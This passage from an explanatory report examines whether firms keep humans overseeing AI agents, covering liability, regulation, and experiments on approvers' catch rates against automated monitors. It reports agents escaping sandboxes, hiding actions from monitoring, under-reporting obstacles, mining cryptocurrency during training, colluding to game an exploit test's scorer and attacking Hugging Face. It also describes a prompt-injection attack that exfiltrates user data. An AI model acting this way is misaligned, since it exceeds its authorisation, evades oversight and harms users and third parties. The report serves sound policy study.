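Small firms can also move faster than these figures suggest, because the owner needs nobody's permission. Entrepreneur's *Small Business Owners Are Now Overseeing Entire Teams of AI Agents*, relaying a New York Times report, describes Scott Bell, a bankruptcy lawyer who uses agents to take on clients, answer routine inquiries and organise financial documents. The agents sometimes wrote to clients and asked follow-up questions without his immediate involvement. At times they worked faster than he could follow,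 and he came to review outcomes instead of doing the tasks himself. Bell is only one case, but wrong advice could badly harm his clients, so unsupervised agents are not confined to low-stakes work.

### Agents inside the AI companies

AI companies have the most capable agents and the staff who know them best, so their practice may indicate where other firms are heading. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. The scale, which Raj explains in *AI is now building AI*, comes from the research organisation Epoch AI and runs from level 0, with no AI involvement, to level 5, with no human in the loop. "Leads" is level 4, where the AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 3, the AI does large parts of the job under close direction. More than 90% of the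 work was at level 3 or above, but none was at level 5.

Anthropic produced the ratings itself from internal records such as Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. "Supervises" could mean anything from reading every result to glancing at a summary. The numbers of agents and decisions better indicate how much a person could check. In August, about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and the company analysed more than a billion of their decisions that month.

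No staff could approve that many decisions, so an automated monitor checks every action before it runs. It blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000 over the month. A second system looks for problems afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. Around 50 of those a week, or one in 2,000, reach a person. Employees also look at the work they have asked for, but most individual actions run without anyone at Anthropic checking them. As with Claude Code, software now does the routine checking, so the quality of oversight depends on how much the software misses.

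The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck in finishing work at Anthropic, which the company describes as an example of Amdahl's law. Anthropic therefore has the same incentive to weaken review as the software company that He and colleagues studied.

OpenAI announced in September that it had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its agents now put in 3.1 workdays for every workday of a human researcher. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Fortune (2026) reports that several internal teams have stopped holding office hours for researchers who need technical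 help, because agents now provide much of that help.

People at OpenAI still choose the research priorities, judge the results and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. They also have to help with some of the work in between, because agents finish only about a third of four-to-eight-hour research tasks on their own.

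## What gives firms reason to keep a human in charge?

Even companies that have automated most of their checking keep people in charge of some decisions. A firm may do so because its agents make mistakes, it has to pay for the damage, a law or an insurer requires human oversight, or its customers want to deal with a person. Most of these are reasons to control an agent, but not necessarily with a person, and a spending limit or an automated reviewer may do that more cheaply than an employee.

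### Unreliable work

In October 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheap model that operates desktop software. OpenAI gives the example of using it to read incoming invoices and enter the details into accounting software. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports the model's error rates on an internal set of prompts that tend to cause mistakes. At low effort, where the model reasons little before answering, GPT-6.1 Terra got 16.7% of them wrong, compared with 53.6% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Terra. At maximum effort, GPT-6.1 Terra got 4.3% wrong.

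Most real invoices are easier than OpenAI's prompts. Suppose a firm handles 10,000 invoices a month, 1% of them are as hard as those prompts, and the model gets all the others right. Each error costs the firm $200. Having an employee check every invoice costs $0.60 each, or $6,000 a month, and catches 90% of the errors.

| Model and effort | Errors a month | Loss that checking prevents |
|---|---|---|
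| GPT-5.6 Terra, low | 54 | $9,600 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, low | 17 | $3,000 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, maximum | 4 | $800 |

Checking every invoice saves more than it costs with the old model, but not with the new one. The firm could also reduce errors more cheaply by having the model reason for longer. Terra's output costs $5 per million tokens, so 10,000 extra tokens of reasoning per invoice would cost $500 a month. If that were enough to raise Terra from low to maximum reasoning effort, it would prevent about $2,500 of losses.

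Unreliable work is probably the strongest reason for firms to keep people checking AI agents today. That reason weakens with each new model for routine jobs, but it should last longer for difficult ones. Even at maximum effort, Terra solves only 50.3% of the tasks on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line problems such as fixing a faulty webpage. Firms also have more reason to check for mistakes they might otherwise notice late. A wrong account number, unlike a program that doesn't run, may go unnoticed until a supplier complains.

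### Who answers for what an agent says or buys?

Firms have argued that they are not responsible for their chatbots' mistakes. The best-known example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After a death in the family, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Air Canada did not allow claims after travel, and the chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct policy.

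Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. The airline had to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

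In May 2026, Germany's Higher Regional Court of Hamm went further and treated a chatbot's false answers as the company's own conduct, as HÄRTING's *A chatbot gone astray* explains. The chatbot of Aesthetify, which sells beauty treatments, had falsely told visitors that the company's two managing directors were specialists in aesthetic medicine or surgery. According to the judgment, which the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW has published, the website itself had never claimed this. The association sued, and the court prohibited the false claims. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) lists the judgment as not yet final in June, because the court had allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

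DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) suggests that courts may in effect be holding firms strictly liable, even if they were careful, for what chatbots say on their own websites. Two cases, one of them under appeal, are weak evidence for this. Rivers also based his decision on a lack of reasonable care, so a firm that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have won.

California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system "autonomously caused the harm". The law took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Baker Botts. A firm can still argue that it could not have foreseen the harm, which may be easier to believe when an agent has pursued its goal in a way nobody considered.

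With orders, the question is whether the other party can hold the firm to a contract. Suppose the bicycle shop's agent orders 1,200 tyres instead of 120. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* describes two doctrines from US law on people who act for others. Under "apparent authority", the order can bind the owner if her own conduct gave the supplier good reason to think the agent was allowed to place it. Under "ratification", she may be bound if she discovers the mistake and knowingly keeps the benefit, for example by selling the tyres. Courts have little experience applying either doctrine to software. Mondaq's *AI agents are starting to act inside the transaction* treats as open questions whether an agent's click binds the person behind it and who pays when the agent buys the wrong product. Baker McKenzie expects that the company and its people will generally be held accountable.

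An agent's owner may not be able to shift liability to its developer. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a US court did let discrimination claims proceed against a company that supplied employers with AI tools for screening job applicants. But an August 2026 decision put responsibility on the user. Amazon had sued Perplexity, whose AI assistant shops on Amazon from customers' accounts, under federal and Californian anti-hacking laws. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the assistant works through the customer's own computer. The appeals court therefore found that the customer, not Perplexity, had probably "accessed" Amazon's systems, and it lifted an order that had kept the assistant off the site.

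The court ruled only on access under those laws. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026) quotes the court as expressly not ruling on "the broader landscape surrounding agentic AI". Amazon may still have claims for breach of its terms of service. The court also noted that the result might differ for an agent that has greater autonomy or that contacts a website directly from its developer's servers. For now, a firm that gives an agent its instructions should expect to be held responsible for what the agent does.

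The strength of this reason depends on the size of the claims. If checking a chat cost 60 Canadian cents, checking every chat would pay only if at least one in about 1,100 led to damages like Moffatt's. Most misled customers probably never sue, and correcting the chatbot once is far cheaper than reading every conversation. The German case is a greater threat to firms because an association can sue even when no single customer has lost enough to make suing worthwhile.

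### Firms that can avoid the bill

Liability changes a firm's decisions only if the firm expects to pay. The owners of a company normally lose no more than they put into it, so a large loss costs the owners of a small company much less than the owners of a big one.

Suppose an agent has a 1% chance each year of causing $5 million of damage to other people, and a reviewer who costs $10,000 a year would halve that chance. The reviewer prevents an average of $25,000 of damage a year, so a firm that could pay the full $5 million would keep the reviewer. A firm with only $100,000 in assets can lose only that much, so the reviewer saves it an average of $500 a year. With these numbers, liability makes the reviewer worth paying for only if the firm has more than $2 million to lose.

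A large firm could try to get the same protection by putting its riskiest agents in a small subsidiary. Frank Fagan, a law professor, thinks existing law can deal with this. In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026), he points to successor liability, which can make a firm answer for the debts of a business it takes over, and to veil-piercing, which lets a court collect a company's debts from its owners. But courts pierce the veil sparingly, usually when the owners have abused the company form and rarely just because the company has little money.

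A firm can also avoid paying for harm that nobody can trace to it. In the earlier example of the leaked customer details, hiring even the reviewer with the 13.6% catch rate would be worth the cost if the shop expected to compensate customers for at least 30% of their losses. If customers can't tell which shop leaked their details, the shop can expect to pay much less.

Insurance could restore some of the incentive. If the law required the small company to insure itself for the full $5 million, a premium that matched the risk would be $50,000 a year without a reviewer and $25,000 with one. The company would then save money by hiring the reviewer.

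Voluntary insurance can weaken a firm's reason to keep a human in charge, because an insured firm no longer bears the whole loss. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. If an insurer adopts one, the firm bears the loss itself and has more reason to check its agents. By contrast, Armilla, a specialist in AI insurance, sells cover underwritten at Lloyd's of London for losses from AI that performs worse than expected. Such cover encourages human review only if the insurer requires it or charges less to firms that use it. To set the right discount, an insurer would need to know how much human review reduces losses, and there are few past claims to learn from. Insurance is therefore probably a weak reason to keep a human in charge for now, though it could become a strong one.

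### Could directors stop checking a better agent?

Company law gives directors a personal reason to care about oversight, because shareholders can sue them for neglecting it. Fagan argues that this duty of oversight may not protect human checks for long. His example is a company whose software prepares tax returns and updates its own advice by reading the tax code. At first, the board may need human specialists to check the updates. Once the software outperforms the specialists, he thinks, the directors could probably fulfil their duties without those checks. They would only have to make sure the software remained better than people, perhaps just by confirming that it was up to date.

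Fagan compares this with two accepted practices. Directors may rely on subordinates as long as they have good-faith reasons for confidence in them, and he would extend this rule to algorithms. Similarly, nobody expects accountants to redo a calculator's sums by hand. He accepts that all corporations today still rely on managerial discretion, but expects oversight to erode as machines get better at more tasks, including monitoring.

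The calculator is a poor comparison for current agents. A reviewer who would do the job worse than the agent may still notice some of its mistakes, as a customer who can't cook may notice that a restaurant has brought the wrong dish. Under the review-cost rule, catching those mistakes can be enough to justify the reviewer's wages. If nobody checks the agent's work, the directors may not find out when the agent stops being better than people.

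Katja Langenbucher, who also teaches law, takes a stricter view of the board's own decisions. In *Ownership and Trust* (Langenbucher, 2025), she argues that directors must "own" them. A board may consult an AI system, even one whose reasoning nobody can explain, just as it may act on an uncertain forecast. But if it commits itself to following the system's recommendations, formally or in practice, it gives up authority that the law requires it to keep. This holds even if the system is more capable than the directors, because the shareholders did not elect it. Fagan reads her as requiring boards to keep some power to overrule the AI.

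Langenbucher and Fagan disagree less than they seem to, because Langenbucher is writing about board decisions and Fagan's example is routine work lower in the company. Langenbucher regards the choice to automate such work mainly as a business judgment, where courts give directors a lot of freedom. A board could therefore let an agent order tyres without approval, provided it had weighed the likely gains against the cost of errors. It would have less freedom if the agent might break the law. Langenbucher's example is a lender whose AI is supposed to ignore applicants' sex but infers it from their first names. A court might not accept that the directors had taken a calculated risk of discrimination.

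Directors' duties are a strong reason to keep people at the top of a company, and Delaware law also requires every director to be human. But the duties are a weak reason to have anyone approve an agent's individual actions. Because they exist mainly to protect the company and its shareholders, they also do little about harm to outsiders that the company will never have to pay for.

### Laws that require human oversight

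Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, ignore or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be aware of "automation bias", the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily. Another article requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

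For most high-risk systems, Article 14 does not require a person to approve each action. A firm could comply by keeping a human on the loop, if that person can actually follow what the system is doing and intervene in time.

The EU has also postponed the requirement. It will apply from December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring and deciding who gets credit, and from August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Until then, Europeans have a narrower protection under data protection law, which gives them a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to fully automated decisions that seriously affect them.

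California's 2026 ban on firing decisions made by AI alone covers only one type of decision. It might not have affected the dismissal at Andon Market, because people reviewed Luna's recommendation before carrying it out. A firm might also formally comply by using a reviewer who approves everything.

These rules cover little of the work that firms are now giving to agents. An agent that buys stock, sets the price of inner tubes, writes software, answers customers' questions or enters invoices does not normally make high-risk decisions under EU law, and it does not dismiss employees. It can still do a lot of damage, such as by emptying an account or leaking customer records. Where the rules do apply, they give firms a strong reason to keep a person involved, because a firm can't avoid them by showing that its agent makes fewer mistakes than a person would.

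### Customers who want a person

Some customers will pay for human involvement even when the agent does good work. Fagan mentions people who prefer a human tax adviser in case of an audit. He expects firms to get around this by keeping people only where customers insist on them, so software would prepare the return and a person would handle the audit.

In 2024, the payments company Klarna announced that its AI customer service assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. The following year, it began recruiting people again so that customers could always speak to a human. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, conceded that focusing too much on cost had lowered the quality of the service. The assistant continued to handle most of the chats.

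No law forced Klarna to give customers back the option of reaching a person, so its decision supports the view that a firm can lose by automating too much. But customers can't ask for a human check that they don't know is missing, and few people who buy brake pads will ask how the shop ordered them. Customers' trust therefore gives firms good reason to keep people in conversations with customers but little reason to keep them in the back office.

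### Why did OpenAI stop its own agents?

AI companies have also voluntarily stopped work after agents got out of control. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that by August 2026 OpenAI had paused some of its training and moved resources to safety because an unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment for testing it. In September, the company again paused training of its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access.

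OpenAI resumed training on October 1 after its 11-day September pause, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, restricted internet access, and improved its monitoring and its ability to shut agents down.

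The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that evaluates AI safety, had found other weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

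In late September, OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been due for release, saying it was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out less than two months later. According to OpenAI's safety report, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra, the version already on sale, on most tests of whether it behaves as intended, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. Because this comparison leaves out the shelved model, it doesn't show how far OpenAI fixed the problems that had held up the release.

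Commercial interest explains fairly well why OpenAI shelved the model. A business customer has little use for an agent that exceeds its permissions and gives a poor account of what it did. In October, OpenAI also released the smaller GPT-6.1 Terra, which it described as more likely than its predecessor to stay within scope. OpenAI seems to have held back one defective product, even though the delay gave Anthropic, its main rival, a chance to win customers.

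Public pressure probably played a larger part in the September pause. It came two months after OpenAI's agents had broken into the company Hugging Face, and OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. The pause also disrupted OpenAI's own work, because it stopped both the training and the internal use of its most advanced models. Anthropic has also delayed training despite the competitive disadvantage.

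But commercial interest and public pressure are hard to separate. OpenAI is raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and has put off its stock market listing until next year. Another break-in could frighten investors and customers and lead to lawsuits, so a company in that position might pause for purely commercial reasons. A small firm with no investors to reassure and no reporters watching would have less reason to pause.

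## Do human approvers catch harmful actions?

A firm that keeps a person in charge usually expects that person to stop harmful actions. The 13.6% catch rate in the earlier examples comes from an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026, when it announced that auto mode would become the default in Claude Code. The experiment suggests that people who approve an agent's commands one at a time stop very few dangerous ones. Reviewers do better in other arrangements.

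### One dangerous command among the routine ones

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the study measured whether the tester approved it. Approving it ran nothing dangerous.

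The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, given the same commands, blocked 937, or 89%. The sample is large enough that chance alone is unlikely to have moved the human figure by more than about two percentage points. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the rest of this table:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
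| **Tester refused it** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

The human testers caught only six of the 116 commands that auto mode wrongly allowed, or about 5%. Adding human review to auto mode would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Testers also stopped fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% of those that came early to about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. Auto mode's rate did not change. Part of the testers' decline could be because people who click quickly see more prompts, and so make up more of the group that reached 50. Tiredness can't be the main explanation for the low catch rate, because even early in a session testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands.

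Anthropic's article doesn't report how many safe commands either reviewer blocked by mistake. This matters because a reviewer that blocked every command would have a catch rate of 100% but be useless. At Gusto, auto mode blocked at least one command in about 10% of sessions since mid-May, but the article doesn't give the number of those blocks that were justified.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared the two kinds of review in real use. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session on how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Deleting rows from a live database, for example, scored 7 out of 10 for severity.

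Among the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm of at least that severity that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode.

Auto mode was still optional rather than randomly assigned, so the people who used it may have had safer projects, newer models or better habits. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not all sessions. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, and the monitoring flagged 300 of the manual ones and 1,000 of the auto mode ones. About 19 manual sessions and 24 auto mode sessions would then be seriously harmful, so auto mode would have the higher rate of serious harm. Anthropic doesn't give the number of sessions behind the percentages.

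The gap is also smaller than the experiment suggests. The testers let through nearly eight times as many dangerous commands as auto mode, but serious harm was only 2.6 times as common in the manual sessions. Users may protect their own databases more carefully than testers protect a test environment. Auto mode may also be worse at recognising harmful commands in real use than in the experiment.

### Is 13.6% too low?

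Anthropic had an interest in the result because it sells both the agent and the automated reviewer, and the article justifies a decision to make that reviewer the default. The article doesn't show the dangerous commands, so outsiders can't judge how hard they were to recognise or whether they suited auto mode. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an independent test, found that automated reviewers that read only a command's text miss much of the harm hidden in the programs the command runs.

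The testers also had little at stake because they were not working on their own code, and some may have assumed that a test environment couldn't be damaged. But people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual, so the figure isn't obviously too low for ordinary users.

Real users' 97% approval rate for prompts doesn't measure how many harmful actions they catch. If only one command in 1,000 is harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands. To estimate a catch rate, researchers need to know which actions were harmful.

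Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, reports a much higher rate. In this preregistered experiment, people from outside the software industry supervised an imaginary assistant through a day of emails, travel and purchases. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The 34 participants who had to approve or block every action blocked about 60% of the seven overreaching actions and allowed 94% of the actions the task required.

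The prompts in Yan's experiment described each action in plain language, and the session had only 18 of them. Unwanted actions were common, which probably kept people alert. Many were mild, however, and some people may have approved the lounge pass because they liked the idea. The 60% suggests that approvers can do far better than 13.6% when they understand the request, but it is not a direct estimate of how many dangerous actions they would stop.

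Participants reported a strong sense of control, even though they let through about 40% of the unwanted actions. A firm therefore can't tell whether its approvers are effective by asking how confident they feel.

### Commands, plans and hidden effects

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that the most common kind of permission prompt in products shows only the command, and that this kind gives the approver the least information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code is in the file. The paper analyzes 290 reports of problems with agents and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, with some reports in both groups.

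Claude Code users reject only 3% of permission prompts but 39% of Claude's plans. Many of the rejected plans probably raise no safety issue, because a user may want a different design, but the rejections do suggest that people read plans. A plan tells the user what the agent is trying to achieve, and there are far fewer plans than commands. But an agent may depart from its plan, or carry it out with a command that has unexpected effects.

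The software developer and blogger Simon Willison accepts that an automated reviewer is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but he is less convinced that it makes agents safe, because 11% of the dangerous commands still got through. He worries most about prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in a web page or file the agent reads. Anthropic reports that none of the 720 attacks in a test it commissioned succeeded against its newest models in auto mode. But even with the permission checks off, only 0.09% succeeded on average, so most of the protection in that test came from the models rather than the reviewer.

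Willison wants more independent confirmation and gives an example of an attack he thinks auto mode might miss. In it, a software package's instructions tell the agent to download files before running the package's tests. The download tool looks ordinary but secretly sends the user's data to the attacker. A person who saw only the command would probably approve it too. Willison would rather keep dangerous tools and sensitive data out of the agent's reach, which protects the user even if every reviewer is fooled.

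### Fatigue, automation bias and the irony of automation

Approvers can miss a harmful action for several reasons. Suppose the bicycle shop's agent asks to order 1,200 tyres instead of 120. After a day of approving orders, the owner may click yes without reading the number. She may read it but assume that the agent has spotted a rise in demand. Or she may suspect a mistake but no longer know how many tyres the shop sells in spring, because the agent has done the ordering for two years.

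The unread number is an example of approval fatigue, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic gives this as a reason for building the automated reviewer. Developers interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. Refusing also took effort. After one developer turned down several requests, the agent tried another approach, and the developer couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Google DeepMind work that anticipates attacks designed to wear approvers down.

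*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of a similar change over months. The study followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents on GitHub. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% from the reviewers' first reviews to their latest. Approval of code written by people fell in the same projects, so reviewers were not just becoming more lenient in general.

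Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, but they can't rule out that the agents' code improved and so deserved more approvals and needed fewer comments. Even late in the study, nearly two-thirds of reviews ended without approval. Reviewing code also differs from approving commands, and a reviewer who reads a finished change can miss harm that the agent did while producing it, such as sending a password to another server.

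Trusting the agent's number is an example of automation bias. Telling the owner to read more carefully won't help much if she treats the agent's order as evidence that the shop needs the tyres. Seeing the agent's number first can also shift her own estimate towards it, an effect called anchoring.

The lost knowledge of spring sales is an example of what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983 called an irony of automation. When a machine takes over a task, the operator gets less practice, loses skill and knows less about what is going on. The machine handles the easy cases, so the operator steps in mainly when something unusual goes wrong, which takes more skill than the routine work. A more reliable machine makes this worse because it gives the operator fewer chances to practise.

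### Does supervising agents erode the skill it requires?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's idea to AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". The user of an agent has to get her own work done while judging whether each of the agent's steps is safe. The agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than she can read them, so she starts relying on shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests. As she does less of the work herself, she loses the knowledge she needs to notice a mistake.

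They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems using signs of user approval. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident, training may favour agents that write smooth summaries and leave out awkward details, even if nobody intends this. Users would then find it even harder to notice problems.

The evidence for these claims is uneven. Research on automation supports the general idea that people who mainly watch a machine become less aware of what it is doing, but the evidence that AI erodes skills is newer and weaker. Mitchell and colleagues cite an observational study of doctors who had used AI during colonoscopies, which can't fully separate the effect of AI from other changes, and a working paper that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. That finding doesn't show whether the writers became worse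 at finding errors. Some of the reports of bored or inattentive supervisors come from personal blogs and Reddit.

These skill studies mostly concern people who used AI to help with a task, not people who supervised an agent for months. A direct test would measure how many harmful actions the same approvers caught before and after a long period of supervision, and compare them with people who had kept doing the work themselves. In Anthropic's experiment, testers got worse within a single session, which is too short to lose much skill, so the result supports the claim about fatigue but not the claim about lost expertise.

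Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, while an agent asks them to authorise actions in a plan that keeps changing. This is a good reason to expect people to adapt more slowly, but it doesn't show that they can't. Experienced Claude Code users approve more automatically but also interrupt the agent more often, which may be a sensible adjustment.

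### Breaks, practice and planted mistakes

Mitchell and colleagues want developers and employers to take the needs of human supervisors as seriously as the abilities of agents. They group their remedies into six categories. The shop examples are this report's own.

| Type of remedy | How the bicycle shop could use it |
|---|---|
| Strategic friction | The owner writes down how many tyres she would order before she sees the agent's figure. |
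| Decision design | The agent presents a week's orders together, so she can compare them with sales. |
| Behavioural monitoring | The software occasionally inserts a fake order for 1,200 tyres to see whether she refuses it. |
| Training and exercises | She does the ordering herself for one week every few months. |
| Workload and scheduling | She and an employee take turns approving orders and have regular breaks. |
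| Role design | The employee gets no bonus for approving orders quickly. |

The fake order is probably the most useful of these to a firm deciding whether to keep its approvers. Airport security uses the same method when it projects images of weapons onto X-rays of real luggage. Anthropic's experiment was in effect a large test of this kind, and a firm could run a small one to measure its own staff's catch rate. With fake orders, the owner would also see mistakes more often, which might help them stay alert.

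Planted mistakes have disadvantages too. They are a form of workplace surveillance, and an employer could use the results to punish staff. Approvers might also learn to recognise the fakes without getting better at finding real mistakes.

The paper proposes these remedies but doesn't test how well they work together for people supervising agents. Most of them also make review more expensive. A company already thinking of dropping approvals to save five minutes per prompt is unlikely to pay for extra breaks and practice weeks unless they help reviewers catch far more harmful actions or someone requires them. Users may also resist the remedies. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people dislike systems that make them rely less on AI.

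### Which approvals are still worth paying for?

In the earlier example, an unreviewed action cost the firm $2 in expected losses, and a human review cost $0.60. An automated reviewer with auto mode's 89% catch rate would reduce the expected loss to $0.22. Even a person who caught everything the software missed could save the firm only $0.22 per action, so paying $0.60 for a human to review every action as well would not make sense.

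The answer is less clear if harm to customers counts too. The total expected loss after the automated review would be $1.10 per action, so a human reviewer would be worth $0.60 if she caught at least 55% of what the software missed. The testers in Anthropic's experiment caught about 5%. Requiring the firm to add a reviewer who performed like those testers would therefore help customers little, but requiring better review could benefit them.

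Human review is much more valuable when a single action can do great damage. Suppose a harmful change to a live customer database would cost the firm $200,000. With the same error rates, the expected loss after automated review is $22. Ten minutes of an employee's time costs $6, so a careful check pays for itself if it catches more than about 27% of the remaining harmful changes. Anthropic recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This recommendation is consistent with its experiment if people pay more attention to a few important decisions than to a stream of routine commands.

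The findings therefore weaken the case for having a person approve every command, but not for having one review plans or unusually dangerous actions. The experiment favours replacing routine prompts with an automated reviewer that works about as well as auto mode did. It gives firms no support for turning off the prompts without a replacement, as many Claude Code users had already done.

If competition pushes a firm to drop approval prompts that its staff approve without reading, the firm loses less protection than the number of prompts suggests. A law that requires a human approver may also achieve little if it doesn't require firms to check how many harmful actions that person stops. Regulators and insurers could ask firms to test their approvers with planted mistakes, which would also give insurers some of the evidence they need to set a discount for human review.

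## What have agents done without authorisation?

Anthropic planted the dangerous commands in its experiment, and approving them did no damage. Since late 2025, AI developers and testers have caught agents taking harmful actions on real systems without instruction or approval. One agent mined cryptocurrency on its developer's servers. Hundreds of others broke into another company, and one invented identities to get malicious code into public software.

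An agent may act without authorisation because its owner drew a limit in the wrong place or never mentioned it. If the bicycle shop's owner tells her agent to find out what tyres cost elsewhere, it might send rival shops fake enquiries because nobody told it not to. An agent may also pursue its assigned goal by forbidden means, such as using another shop's password to see wholesale prices. Or it may acquire resources, such as money or computing, for later steps. These causes can overlap, since a stolen password is also a resource. Clearer instructions can fix missing or misplaced limits, but they do little about an agent that already ignores its instructions.

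### Mining cryptocurrency during training

*Let It Flow* (2025) describes how a team using Alibaba's cloud trained a coding agent called ROME. The agent repeatedly attempted programming tasks in a sandbox, and the training software rewarded its successes. One morning, the cloud's firewall reported a burst of violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining.

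The team first suspected a faulty setting or an intruder, but the violations recurred at irregular times over several training runs. The team then compared the alerts with its training records and found that they matched episodes in which the agent was running code. The agent had used some of the team's graphics processors to mine cryptocurrency, which took computing away from its own training. It had also opened a connection to an outside address that could have let someone get around the firewall.

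No task requested or required any of this. The first warning came from the firewall, not from anyone following the training. The team's account doesn't date the first violation, so the delay before discovery is unknown. It also doesn't give the amount mined or identify who would have received the money.

### Why did 700 agents attack Hugging Face?

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. In July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents tasks from ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Each agent had to retrieve a secret code from a target program, using only the flaw named in its instructions. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do. The agents were supposed to have no internet access or contact with each other.

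The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be broken into through the specified flaw, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Agents given these impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and found that they could leave messages for each other on an internal server meant for downloading software. About 1,200 agents did so between July 8 and 13, posting more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of them went on to take part in the attack.

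Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the secret codes without breaking into anything. They had also read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would check the record of their work and reject any code obtained the wrong way. They searched Hugging Face for records of other runs that might show how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the codes they already had.

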